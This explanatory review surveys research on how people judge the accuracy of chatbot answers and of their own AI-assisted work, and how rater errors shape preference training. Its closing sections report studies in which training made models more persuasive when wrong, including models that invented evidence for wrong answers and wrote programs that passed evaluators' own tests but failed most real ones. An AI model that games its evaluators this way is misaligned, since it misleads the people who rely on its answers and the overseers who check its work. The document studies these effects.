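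In the 2008 experiment, 41 psychology students answered 105 two-choice general-knowledge questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 50% to 100%. Koriat deliberately included misleading questions. He sorted the questions by whether at least 28 of the 41 students chose the same answer, which is more agreement than chance would usually produce. For each student, he calculated gamma, a correlation between confidence and accuracy that runs from −1 to 1. Gamma can be converted into the probability that a student was more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one, excluding ties.

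| | Most students right | No clear majority | Most students wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 35 | 57 | 13 | 105 |
| Gamma | .47 | .04 | −.24 | .24 |
| Chance that the right answer has higher confidence | 74% | 52% | 38% | 62% |

On the 13 misleading questions, students were right 23% of the time, but their confidence averaged 69%. The higher-scoring half of the students showed the same reversal, so knowing more did not prevent it. However, one student told Koriat that he knew the capital of Australia because he had lived in Canberra most of his life.

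The students' behaviour fits the explanation. They were more confident in answers they chose quickly, and on misleading questions they chose the wrong answers faster. When they retook the test after a short break, they repeated 83% of their answers. Their original confidence had averaged 72.5% for the answers they repeated and 56.4% for those they changed. But speed and consistency were only weakly related, so people may use them as separate cues.

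### How the choice of questions changes the result

The reversal also occurs outside general knowledge. Koriat (2011) found it when people compared things they saw, such as the lengths of two lines. His 2018 paper brings together 16 experiments that show it, five of them by other researchers.

If confidence follows the majority answer, the overall link between confidence and accuracy depends on how many misleading questions a test contains. Koriat tested this with 120 students and 124 questions from five kinds of task. Half were ordinary questions, which most students got right, and half were misleading questions, which most got wrong. The students' confidence averaged about 70% on both, but they were right 69% of the time on the ordinary questions and 31% of the time on the misleading ones.

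The students were well calibrated on the ordinary questions alone, but overconfident by 20 percentage points on the full set. Their resolution, measured by AUC2 (where 0.5 is chance), was 0.60 on ordinary questions, 0.43 on misleading ones and 0.52 overall. AUC2 was 0.67 in an earlier study, in which Koriat picked pairs of European countries at random and asked which was larger.

Koriat's principle may explain some of the differences between lies and headlines. Dobbs and colleagues' participants judged about 80% of headlines correctly, so few of the headlines can have misled most people, and confidence was a good guide to accuracy. People catch only 47% of lies, so the average lie fools slightly more than half of them. The principle would also predict Battista's finding that confidence rose with accuracy when people judged honest speakers but fell as accuracy rose when they judged liars.

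False chatbot answers probably vary in the same way. People who spot an obvious error should be confident and right. But when most readers accept a subtle error, the principle predicts that they will be more confident than the few who reject it. Many of the slightly false answers in the search experiment described earlier may have contained such subtle errors, since people tended to rate them as accurate, but the published averages aren't enough to test the prediction.

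Asking someone else may not help with such errors. In another study that Koriat describes, group discussion made people more accurate on ordinary questions but less accurate on misleading ones. When a friend finds the same false answer convincing for the same reasons, their agreement makes a person more confident but is little extra evidence that the answer is true.

### Reasons that are hard to check

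Readers can also look for mistakes in the reasons a chatbot gives. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, use the term error verifiability for how well a model's justification helps people judge whether its answer is right. They measure it by comparing verdicts on the answer alone with verdicts on the answer and its justification. This gives four groups:

- **False positives (FP):** wrong answers that the rater accepted without seeing the justification.
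- **True negatives (TN):** wrong answers that the rater rejected without it.
- **False negatives (FN):** right answers that the rater rejected without it.
- **True positives (TP):** right answers that the rater accepted without it.

For each group, the researchers calculate the share of verdicts that are correct once the rater can read the justification. The final score, v_bal, is the average of the four:

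**v_bal = ¼ × (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP)**

A rater who accepts every answer after reading the justifications scores 0 on both groups of wrong answers and 1 on both groups of right ones. Their overall score is therefore 0.5, the same as guessing would give, even if the model is right 90% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues first tested 19 university students on 40 answers to competition-style maths problems, ten from each group. Each student judged eight answers without justifications and eight others with them. They were right 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% with them. With only about 150 judgments of each kind, chance could easily produce that difference, so it doesn't show that the justifications made the students less accurate, but they clearly didn't help much. The students had to pass a maths test to take part and could work out many of the problems themselves, so the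 result may not apply to readers who depend on the justification.

The rest of the study used three AI models in place of people. The models' verdicts on the students' 40 problems had agreed with the students' verdicts at a kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Zhu and colleagues call this high, but many researchers would call it moderate.

More accurate models were not easier for the AI judges to check. On primary-school maths problems, three models that were right 75% to 88% of the time had v_bal scores between 0.76 and 0.80, while four that were right 93% to 98% of the time scored between 0.57 and 0.65. When the judges had at first accepted a wrong answer from DeepSeek-V3, one of those four, they noticed the error in only 7% of cases after reading its justification. One exception was Llama 4 Maverick, which was right 90% of the time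 on the competition problems and had the highest v_bal of the seven models there.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that current training makes models more persuasive as they become more capable. But strong models may also score badly because they no longer make easy mistakes, and their remaining errors are hard to spot however they are worded. Mistakes in the answer key could also contribute. If a model is right 98% of the time, even a few such mistakes would account for many of its supposed errors, and judges would be marked wrong for accepting correct answers.

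### Preference training and persuasive errors

Comparing versions of the same model comes closer to isolating the effect of training. Zhu and colleagues compared two small models before and after direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to produce the preferred of two answers. For one of them, Tulu 3.1, the judges' success on wrong answers they had first accepted fell from 0.717 to 0.602 on the primary-school problems. The researchers think the training made wrong answers read more smoothly and removed signs that had revealed errors.

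That was the largest fall among eight combinations of model and question set. The table compares it with the average of all eight, calculated from the published scores.

| Share of correct verdicts with justification | Tulu, before | Tulu, after | Average of eight, before | Average of eight, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, accepted at first (FP) | 0.717 | 0.602 | 0.554 | 0.517 |
| Wrong answers, rejected at first (TN) | 0.872 | 0.824 | 0.904 | 0.864 |
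| Right answers, rejected at first (FN) | 0.872 | 0.889 | 0.512 | 0.625 |
| Right answers, accepted at first (TP) | 0.955 | 0.977 | 0.878 | 0.895 |
| v_bal | 0.854 | 0.823 | 0.712 | 0.725 |

After preference optimisation, the judges accepted more answers, both right and wrong, so the main change was in response bias, as described in the first section. Overall v_bal rose in six of the eight combinations because the judges gained more on right answers than they lost on wrong ones, but they still became worse at catching errors. The training also made the models more accurate, so some of this decline may again come from there being fewer easy mistakes to catch.

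Changing only the style of a justification helped little. When Zhu and colleagues had a model rewrite justifications to be simpler, more formal or divided into steps, v_bal decreased for every model on the primary-school problems, and results elsewhere were mixed. Rewrites that added outside information worked better. In one method, a stronger model checked each claim, and the justification was rewritten with the doubtful ones marked. This raised v_bal by 0.03 to 0.09 on two sets of factual questions.

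Making the least confident answers sound unsure also helped very little, usually by less than 0.02, and making *every* answer sound unsure worked about as well. This seems to conflict with Steyvers and colleagues' finding that people judged answers better when the wording matched the model's confidence, but their participants gave percentages, which a slight hint can change, whereas v_bal counts only yes-or-no verdicts. The models in Zhu and colleagues' study also seem to have been poor at recognising their own errors, so wording based on their confidence couldn't help readers much.

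### Labels that name the writer

People also judge an argument by who seems to have written it. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, showed 505 American adults 32 comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a logical fallacy, such as one arguing that fear of snakes had long saved lives in Nepal, so people should stick to the tradition. Four groups were told that the comments were by a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance or an AI with human assistance, and a fifth group saw no label. In fact, people had written all the comments with AI assistance.

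Participants rated the logic of each comment from 1 to 5. These are the averages for the comments with fallacies:

| Label | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.40 |

The human labels reduced the difference between ratings of sound and flawed comments from well over a point to about half a point. They did not simply make people more generous, since sound comments averaged 3.84 and got similar ratings under every label. People who saw the human labels also finished about three minutes sooner, which Nahar and colleagues take as a sign that they thought less carefully.

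Participants' confidence averaged 3.86 out of 5 for flawed comments and 3.90 for sound ones, and did not differ significantly between labels. Those who believed a human had led the writing were much worse at recognising bad arguments but felt about as sure as everyone else.

Someone using a chatbot knows that an AI wrote the answer, so these labels matter more when somebody passes the answer on. The Birmingham committee, for instance, read about the invented West Ham match in a police report. Readers may be less critical of a false AI answer that reaches them under a human name. The experiment is only indirect evidence for this because it tested fallacies, which a careful reader can find in the text itself, whereas recognizing an invented football match takes outside knowledge.

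Nahar and colleagues also had three AI models rate the comments, and the labels had little effect on the models' ratings. A cue that strongly affects people can evidently have little effect on AI judges. This is a reason to be cautious about Zhu and colleagues' results, although that study used different models and a different task.

### When ease is a good guide

Reber and Unkelbach (2010) argue in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* that ease of processing is a reliable cue to truth if most of the statements a person has met are true. For example, if someone has read 100 claims about a subject and 90 are true, a claim that feels familiar because it is one of those 100 has a 90% chance of being true. People may also learn what familiarity indicates in a particular setting. *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information*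 reports that repetition can make information seem more fake as well as more true.

Koriat defends people's reliance on such cues for a similar reason. Most people are right about most everyday questions, so a quick rule that follows the majority usually gives the right amount of confidence. He considers a few confident mistakes acceptable for such a simple rule.

This argument is weaker for chatbots, because a chatbot can make a claim easy to read even if the reader has never met it before. *Truth feels easy* reports five experiments with 712 participants, who judged statements easier to read when they knew them to be true. When they did not know whether a statement was true, true statements were no easier to read than false ones. Ease therefore seems to reflect what readers already believe, so it is little help in judging a chatbot's answers to questions people ask because they don't know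 the answer.

Even when most answers are true, ease of reading helps a reader find the false ones only if they read less easily than the true ones. Suppose 980 of 1,000 answers are true. A reader who trusts every answer that reads easily will nearly always be right, but may still miss most of the 20 errors. If 90% of both the true and the false answers read easily, 100 answers will seem awkward, and a reader who checks them all will find only two errors. If instead only 40% of the false answers read easily, 110 answers will seem awkward, and a reader who checks those will find 12 errors.

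## Does working with AI make people worse at judging their own accuracy?

Many people use chatbots to help produce their own work, such as homework or a report for an employer. The accuracy of that work depends partly on what they know and partly on how good the AI is, so they can misjudge it by overrating the AI or by losing track of what they know themselves. Accurate information about the AI would help only with the first problem.

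### Saying "I don't know"

Someone who knows those limits will sometimes decline to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether people still do this when an AI offers them an answer. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could leave any question blank or write that they didn't know.

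The researchers chose these questions to make the AI fail. Few people write about such details online, so a language model trained on online text tends to invent them. Step 3.5 Flash, the model in the experiments, was nearly always wrong.

In the first experiment, some participants could ask the model each question. They declined to answer 6% of the questions, compared with 36% for people without AI. The second experiment had 310 participants, and those who asked for advice saw one of three answers that the researchers had saved from the first experiment. This time, people declined 3% of the questions with AI and 44% without it.

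Three further experiments added financial incentives. Half of the participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, but declining cost nothing.

| | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Confidence ratings after each question** | | | | |
| No money | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Money | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
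| **Payment reminder with each question** | | | | |
| No money | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Money | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| **Payment reminder, AI advice shown automatically** | | | | |
| No money | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Money | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI were somewhat more careful when money was at stake. When they could choose whether to see advice, they asked for it less often (4.9 times out of six instead of 5.4 in the experiment with confidence ratings), and they gave more right answers. But they still answered nearly every question, even though declining cost nothing and answering made money on average only if the chance of being right was above 50%. In the experiment with confidence ratings, the published figures imply that people lost about 7 cents on average without AI and about 38 cents with it.

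People without AI got more questions right, so some people with AI must have given up answers they knew or could have guessed. Without money at stake, people with AI scored between 7% and 11%, about what they would have scored by copying the AI's answers. Of the 18 saved answers, one was right by the researchers' own marking key (the turtle in the film *Momo* is green) and another was arguably right (the football team wore white with blue trim). Copying would therefore score about 6%, or 11% if the second is counted as right.

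### Confidence in an answer nobody gave

In one of the experiments, people also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. When no money was at stake, confidence averaged 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it, although people were right far less often with it. If the ratings are read as percentages, people were overconfident by about 2 points without AI and 66 points with it. When money was at stake, the overconfidence of people with AI fell to 56 points, mostly because they gave more right answers.

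People who declined a question still had to rate their confidence, and it isn't clear what they should have entered. They might have chosen 0 because they had no answer, or 100 because they were certain that they didn't know. This affects the comparison because people without AI declined 17% of the questions and people with AI only 1%. But the ambiguity can't explain the 46-point gap in average confidence between the two groups. If everyone who declined entered 0, confidence in actual answers averaged about 36 without AI and 77 with it, a gap of 41 points. If they entered 100, the gap would be larger than 46.

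The confidence rating may have changed people's behaviour, though. People without AI declined to answer less often in this experiment than in the other four, and Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that asking about confidence encouraged them to guess.

The size of the effect depends on questions the researchers chose to make one model fail. When they put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in July 2026, all three failed the hardest one, about the car a character drives, but often answered the others correctly. If a model got five of the six right, people who copied it would be right 83% of the time, and an average confidence of 76% would be slightly too low.

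### Reasoning tests with ChatGPT

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, used questions that the AI usually got right. In their first experiment, 246 people in the US worked on 20 logic problems from the entrance test for American law schools, with ChatGPT (GPT-4o) open beside the questions. They had to send it at least one message about each problem. On average, they thought they had solved 16.5 problems but had solved 13.0. An earlier sample of 3,543 people who worked without AI averaged 9.5. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7, so the people using it did slightly worse than if they had accepted its answers.

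People who work alone also tend to overestimate their scores, so an overestimate of 3.5 problems doesn't show that AI made people worse at judging themselves. The researchers' statistical model suggested that AI users overrated themselves more than the earlier sample had. But participants may have had little motivation to judge themselves carefully, so in a second experiment the researchers promised a bonus for accurate estimates. The earlier sample had received no such offer, so the researchers also recruited a new group to work without AI. Of the 452 participants in the second experiment, 245 used ChatGPT and 207 did not.

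| | Without AI | With ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, of 20 | 9.7 | 13.3 |
| Own estimate | 13.6 | 17.1 |
| Overestimate | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Average confidence when right (0 to 100) | 78 | 86 |
| Average confidence when wrong (0 to 100) | 73 | 83 |
| Resolution (AUC2, where 0.5 is chance) | 0.61 | 0.62 |

Using ChatGPT raised people's scores and their estimates of those scores by almost the same amount, so they overestimated themselves about as much as people who worked alone. Judged by their confidence, they were also no worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, although both groups did this poorly. HIIT, a Finnish research institute, announced the work under the title *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a claim the second experiment doesn't support.

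Nobody could claim to have solved more than 20 problems, which left ChatGPT users less room to overestimate their scores and could have hidden a harmful effect of AI. The researchers accounted for this limit in their model and still found no clear difference between the groups in how much people overrated themselves.

### The Dunning-Kruger pattern with AI

Fernandes and colleagues also report that the Dunning-Kruger effect, which some psychologists consider mostly a statistical artefact, disappeared when people used AI. Their model gives each person a level of skill, θ, and uses it to predict both the score and the person's estimate of it:

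**share solved = Φ(θ)**

**share the person thinks they solved = Φ((θ + b) / σ)**

The function Φ turns a position on the bell curve into a share, reversing the function z in the first section. A positive b means that people generally overrate themselves. If σ is greater than 1, people's estimates vary less than their skills do, and weak performers overrate themselves more than strong ones. The researchers say there is a Dunning-Kruger effect when b is positive and σ is greater than 1.

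In the second experiment, b was 0.75 and σ was 1.53 without AI, compared with 0.63 and 1.13 with it. By these values, someone without AI who solves 31% of the problems would overestimate their score by 26 percentage points, while someone who solves 69% would overestimate it by 10. With AI, the same two people would overestimate their scores by 24 and 15 points, so the difference between their overestimates shrinks from 16 points to 9.

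This flatter pattern doesn't mean that AI users judged their own performance better. ChatGPT made their scores more alike, reducing the standard deviation from 3.6 problems to 2.4, so the differences in ability that people could overlook were smaller. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that AI may have made people equally skilled while leaving them just as unaware of how they had done. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes this as a decoupling of performance from self-assessment. The two were still correlated, though, at .34 among ChatGPT users in the second experiment.

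People who said they understood the technical side of AI didn't solve more problems than others, but they overestimated their scores slightly more, with a correlation of about .20 in both experiments. The researchers present this as a paradox, because knowing about AI should help people use it well. But they measured knowledge of AI by asking people to rate their own. People who rate themselves generously on one question will probably do so on another, and that alone could produce a correlation of this size, without any effect of real knowledge.

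### Advice that people could have checked

People can solve a puzzle by thinking harder, but they can't work out a forgotten fact, such as the colour of a uniform, that way. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used an adapted form of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose puzzles have an obvious answer that is wrong. In the best-known example from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

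*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes three experiments in which a total of 1,372 people could consult an AI assistant whose accuracy the researchers secretly controlled. Accurate advice improved people's performance, while faulty advice made them perform worse than people without AI. Consulting the assistant also raised people's confidence, even when it led them to a wrong answer. Marcoccia and colleagues report that neither incentives nor time pressure eliminated this pattern.

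Shaw and Nave call it "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny and let it override their own judgment. Some participants may instead have thought about a puzzle, doubted their own answer and decided the assistant was more likely to be right. But checking the answer to a puzzle like the one about the bat and the ball takes only a few seconds. If the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the total is $1.20. It is therefore much harder to argue here than for the film questions that people had only the AI to rely on.

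### Confidence before and after advice

Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, measured people's confidence before and after they saw advice. In one experiment, 300 people planned four events, such as a camping trip and a dinner party. They rated their confidence in planning each event from 1 to 7, before and after planning it. About half, chosen at random, saw a plan written by GPT-4 for the second and third events.

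The study found no average difference in self-confidence between people who saw the AI's advice and people who did not (p = .999), although the researchers conclude that seeing it raised self-confidence. The advice may have weakened the link between people's self-confidence before and after planning, but the evidence for this was thin (p = .042). People who started one standard deviation below average ended about 0.11 standard deviations more confident with advice than without it, while those who started one above average ended about 0.11 less confident. The advice clearly raised people's confidence in the AI.

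The evidence that people failed to check the advice is stronger. The researchers had removed three important steps from each AI plan. People who saw these plans included 17.9% of the missing steps in their own, compared with 24.7% for people without advice. Their plans were still more complete overall, covering 56% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 44%. They missed the removed steps even though the researchers offered $10 for the most complete plan.

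*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer effect on confidence. Participants answered yes-or-no questions and stated the probability that each answer was right. In a first experiment without AI, they were right 66% of the time and 70% confident, so they were overconfident by only 4 points.

In a second experiment, participants answered in the same way, then saw an answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1 and could revise their answer and their confidence. A control group could also revise, but saw no AI answer. The comparison is needed because people might improve or become more confident just by looking at a question again.

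Seeing a model's answer raised people's accuracy by 5.6 to 7 points but raised their confidence more. Overconfidence grew by 4.2 points when people saw only the answer and by 7.6 points when they also saw how confident the model was. Steyvers and colleagues had found that people judged a model's answers better when the wording matched the model's confidence, but they took that confidence from the model's internal probabilities. Sun and colleagues asked the models to state their confidence, and the models overestimated their accuracy by at least 20 points.

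The gains in accuracy and the added overconfidence both came from questions on which people had been unsure. People who gave themselves a 50% chance were right 54% of the time, so they had good reason to adopt the answer of a model that was right about two times in three. But they should then have been only about 66% sure. On questions where people started with below-average confidence, seeing the model's answer raised accuracy by 8.6 points and overconfidence by 7.0. When they also saw the model's confidence, accuracy rose by 11.9 points and overconfidence by 14.1.

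### When relying on AI is reasonable

People have good reason to rely on a tool that is usually right. *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) points out that people have long used calculators and satellite navigation to save mental effort, and argues that the risks of AI depend on how people use it. Someone who expects an AI to be right 76% of the time should be 76% confident after copying its answer. If they win 10 cents for a right answer and lose 10 cents for a wrong one, they should expect to gain about 5 cents by answering. The people who answered film questions had no obvious way of knowing that the researchers had chosen questions the AI would get wrong.

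Marcoccia and colleagues reply that relying on the AI can't have been sensible in their experiments, because its advice was usually wrong. That shows trusting it turned out badly, but people may still have had good reason to trust it. The effect of money is better evidence for their view. When the AI's answers appeared automatically, people with money at stake saw the same advice as everyone else but were right twice as often (14% against 7%), so at least some of the others could have done better by taking more care.

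People can also rely on AI too little. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports that people who overestimated their own performance relied less on an AI system and did worse than people who judged it accurately. Part of this difference is mechanical, as in the news surveys. But someone who wrongly believes they know better than a good AI will reject advice that would have helped.

In their first experiment, Fernandes and colleagues asked participants about the AI's performance and their own separately, to find out whether people had misjudged the AI or themselves. After using ChatGPT, participants thought it would have solved almost 18 of the 20 problems alone, about four more than it did. They thought they would have solved 11.6 without it, the same number they had predicted beforehand. This estimate was probably too high, since the earlier sample averaged 9.5, but using ChatGPT had not raised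 it. Participants mainly overrated the AI, and someone who copies an AI they believe solves 18 problems will naturally expect a score well above 13.

A later task without AI can show whether people have started to mistake the AI's ability for their own. In a study by Colombatto and colleagues, all participants planned the first and last events without help. Those who received advice in between were no more confident about the last event than those who did not.

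In another of their experiments, 200 people chose whether to ask for advice. Among those who asked, the more confident people produced slightly *less* complete plans. When the researchers instead assigned advice at random, more confident people produced more complete plans, and advice did not significantly change the link between confidence and completeness. The earlier result may therefore reflect who chooses to ask for advice, rather than harm that advice does to self-knowledge.

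These results suggest that using AI for a short time mostly leads people to overrate the AI, without making them worse at judging themselves. Researchers could test this more strictly by telling people how often the AI is right, which none of these researchers did. Suppose participants know that the AI gets 70% of a certain kind of question right. They answer each question, see the AI's answer and then revise their own. If they are 90% sure of copied answers that they can't check, they are trusting the AI too much. They have stopped using what they know if they keep giving up answers that they were 95% sure of and that usually prove right.

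Using AI for months could also affect self-knowledge by changing the skill that people are trying to judge. Fernandes and colleagues cite research by Bastani and others in which ChatGPT improved students' maths performance by 48%, but the students later did 17% worse in exams than a control group. If the control group scored 60 points both times, students with ChatGPT would have scored about 89 in practice and 50 in the exam. A student who judged their ability by the practice score would overestimate their exam score by about 39 points.

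## What happens when overconfident judges train AI models?

People's judgments of chatbot answers also shape future chatbots, because developers train models on them. In preference training, people compare answers, and developers adjust the model to produce more answers like the ones people chose. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agentic Large Language Models* that this is a standard stage in building a language model, after the model has learned from a huge amount of text and from examples of good answers. If the people comparing answers mistake false ones for true, the model can learn to give false answers.

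### From choices to rewards

Training begins with raters, who read a question with two answers and choose the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score, r, so that the scores predict the raters' choices. The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model:

**P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))**

If both answers have the same score, raters should split evenly. If A scores one point higher, about 73% of raters should choose A. Turned around, the formula gives the difference in reward that follows from a given split:

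**r_A − r_B = ln(share choosing A / share choosing B)**

Finally, the AI model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the AI model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. They also limit how far it can move from its earlier behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of this step, in which training changes the odds of giving answer A rather than answer B as follows:

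**new odds = old odds × e^(β(r_A − r_B))**

Here β stands for how hard the developers push the model towards high rewards. Direct preference optimisation trains the AI model on raters' choices without a separate reward model, so their mistakes can get into the model in the same way.

### Random and shared errors

Some of the raters' mistakes are random. Suppose 90% of careful raters would choose a true answer over a false one, which gives the true answer a reward advantage of ln 9, or about 2.20. If tired raters reverse one choice in five at random, 74% choose the true answer, and its advantage shrinks to about 1.05. The true answer still has the higher reward, and would keep it unless raters reversed at least half of their choices. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) gives a more general proof that a reward model fitted to noisy choices can, with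 high probability, still rank answers correctly.

Mistakes that many raters share do more harm than mistakes that vary from rater to rater. Suppose a question has a plain true answer and a fluent false one, and 60% of raters choose the false one. The false answer then gets a reward advantage of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Asking more people only measures the wrong preference more precisely. Chance typically moves the result by about five percentage points with 100 raters and about half a point with 10,000. The reward model also scores answers that no rater has seen, using features that the chosen answers had in common, so if raters often mistake fluency for accuracy, it rewards fluency itself.

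The basic formula counts every choice equally, however sure the rater felt. Giving confident choices more weight helps only where resolution is positive, meaning that raters are surer when they are right. Suppose 60% of raters chose the false answer and 40% the true one, and that choices made with twice the confidence count double. If the 60% are twice as sure, the false answer gets 120 points per 100 raters and the true one 40, so the false answer's advantage rises to ln 3, or about 1.10. If the 40% are twice as sure instead, the true answer leads by 80 points to 60, an advantage of about 0.29. Overconfidence that all raters share equally makes no difference, because doubling everyone's weight leaves the ratio unchanged. By Koriat's consensuality principle, the majority tends to feel surer whether or not it is right, so weighting would probably strengthen popular errors.

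The table uses the idealised formula to show how these differences affect a model that gives the false answer 30% of the time before training.

| Raters' choices | Reward advantage of the false answer | False answers after mild training (β = 1) | False answers after strong training (β = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% choose the false answer | −0.41 | 22% | 5% |
| 60% choose it | 0.41 | 39% | 76% |
| 60% choose it, then one choice in five is random error | 0.24 | 35% | 59% |
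| 60% choose it and are twice as sure, with weighting | 1.10 | 56% | 99% |

If a slim majority of raters prefer the false answer, strong training can produce a model that usually gives it. The result also depends on how often the model gave the false answer before training. If that rate was 1%, mild training with an advantage of 0.41 raises it to only 1.5%.

Overconfidence can also do harm when nobody records it, because people who feel sure have little reason to check the facts. If a third of the raters who chose the false answer had doubted themselves, looked up the facts and switched, the split would have been 60 to 40 in favor of the true answer. Overconfidence could plausibly affect training this way, but the experiments below measured people's accuracy much better than their confidence.

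### Assertive wording

Raters can mistake an assertive tone for accuracy. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested this by having five language models summarise news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. Hidden instructions told the models to sound cautious or authoritative, or to use simple or complex language. Online workers looked for errors in 1,500 of the outputs, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 themselves. The table leaves out outputs where the model refused to answer.

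| Instruction to the model | Outputs in which workers found a factual error | Outputs in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The workers found errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious outputs, but at less than a tenth of it in authoritative ones. The exact ratios are uncertain, because the researchers' percentages seem to come from only 50 to 60 outputs of each kind, and the researchers were not neutral judges of their own hypothesis. They also seem to have used the most common verdict among several workers, so an error that only one worker noticed would not have counted. They did not ask the workers how confident they were.

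Raters in preference training usually judge overall quality rather than count errors, so Hosking and colleagues had other workers score the outputs for quality. More assertive outputs got higher scores, with a correlation of .68, though outputs may have seemed more assertive because they were better. In a related experiment, factual errors lowered quality scores much less than refusals did.

Reward models can also pick up a bias against hedging. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Human raters were also biased against hedging, but did not favour emphatic wording. Raters may therefore penalise doubt more than they reward certainty. A model then loses reward for expressing uncertainty, even where that would help readers.

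In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of stated confidence by making two copies of the same answer and adding a random confidence score to each. One copy got a score between 7 and 10 out of 10, and the other between 0 and 3. Reward models consistently favoured the more confident copy, even when the copied answer was the worse of the two in its original pair. A model trained by direct preference optimisation showed the same bias.

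Their simplest remedy changes how developers calculate the reward:

**adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average r) × (confidence − 0.5)**

Here r is the answer's score without its stated confidence. Suppose the average r is 1. An answer with an r of 2 gets an adjusted score of 2.8 if the model states 90% confidence and 1.2 if it states 10%. An answer with an r of 0 gets −0.8 at 90% confidence and 0.8 at 10%. The model therefore scores best by stating high confidence in good answers and low confidence in poor ones.

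On a set of common-sense questions, this reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of a small Llama model from 0.173 after ordinary training to 0.046, while its accuracy stayed at about 77%. But its resolution, meaning how well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, hardly changed. The AUC was 0.58 both times, where 0.5 is chance. The model had mostly just become less confident overall.

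The remedy also needs no answer key, which saves work but makes it depend on the reward model. If raters' mistakes have led the reward model to score a fluent false answer highly, the adjusted reward encourages the AI model to sound even more confident in it.

Ordinary preference training had mixed effects on calibration in Leng and colleagues' experiments, although they write that it makes calibration worse. For the Llama model, expected calibration error (ECE) fell in nine of 12 comparisons, partly because the model got more answers right while its stated confidence stayed very high.

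### Training that raised approval but not accuracy

Unlike these experiments, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether preference training makes a model's errors more convincing to people. People judged the work of small language models before and after this training.

In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the story and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to decide whether the program worked.

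The researchers trained the story model with two different reward models. One had learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other from the choices of users of Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots. For programming, they didn't have enough human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. They chose this reward because the students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. Its correlation with the students' verdicts was .59, almost as high as the correlation of .63 between the students' own verdicts.

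| | Stories, reward model for arguments | Stories, Chatbot Arena reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts, before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Wrong verdicts, after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| False acceptance, before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| False acceptance, after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

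People approved the models' work more often after training, although it was hardly more correct. The false acceptance rates cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so changes in which questions it got wrong don't affect them.

The evaluators became more trusting, and they also seem to have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. With the Chatbot Arena reward model, about half of the story answers were right both before and after training. If evaluators had simply become equally more willing to accept right and wrong answers, the drop in false rejections would have roughly cancelled out the rise in false acceptances. But their total errors rose by more than seven points.

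The evaluators hadn't become careless. They used the full three minutes on stories both before and after the models were trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original ones. Wen and colleagues found that the trained model that answered questions about stories was better at inventing evidence and arguing consistently for a wrong answer, while the trained programming model wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. One such program passed all four tests that an evaluator wrote, and the evaluator was 100% sure it was correct, but it passed only 27% of the full set of tests.

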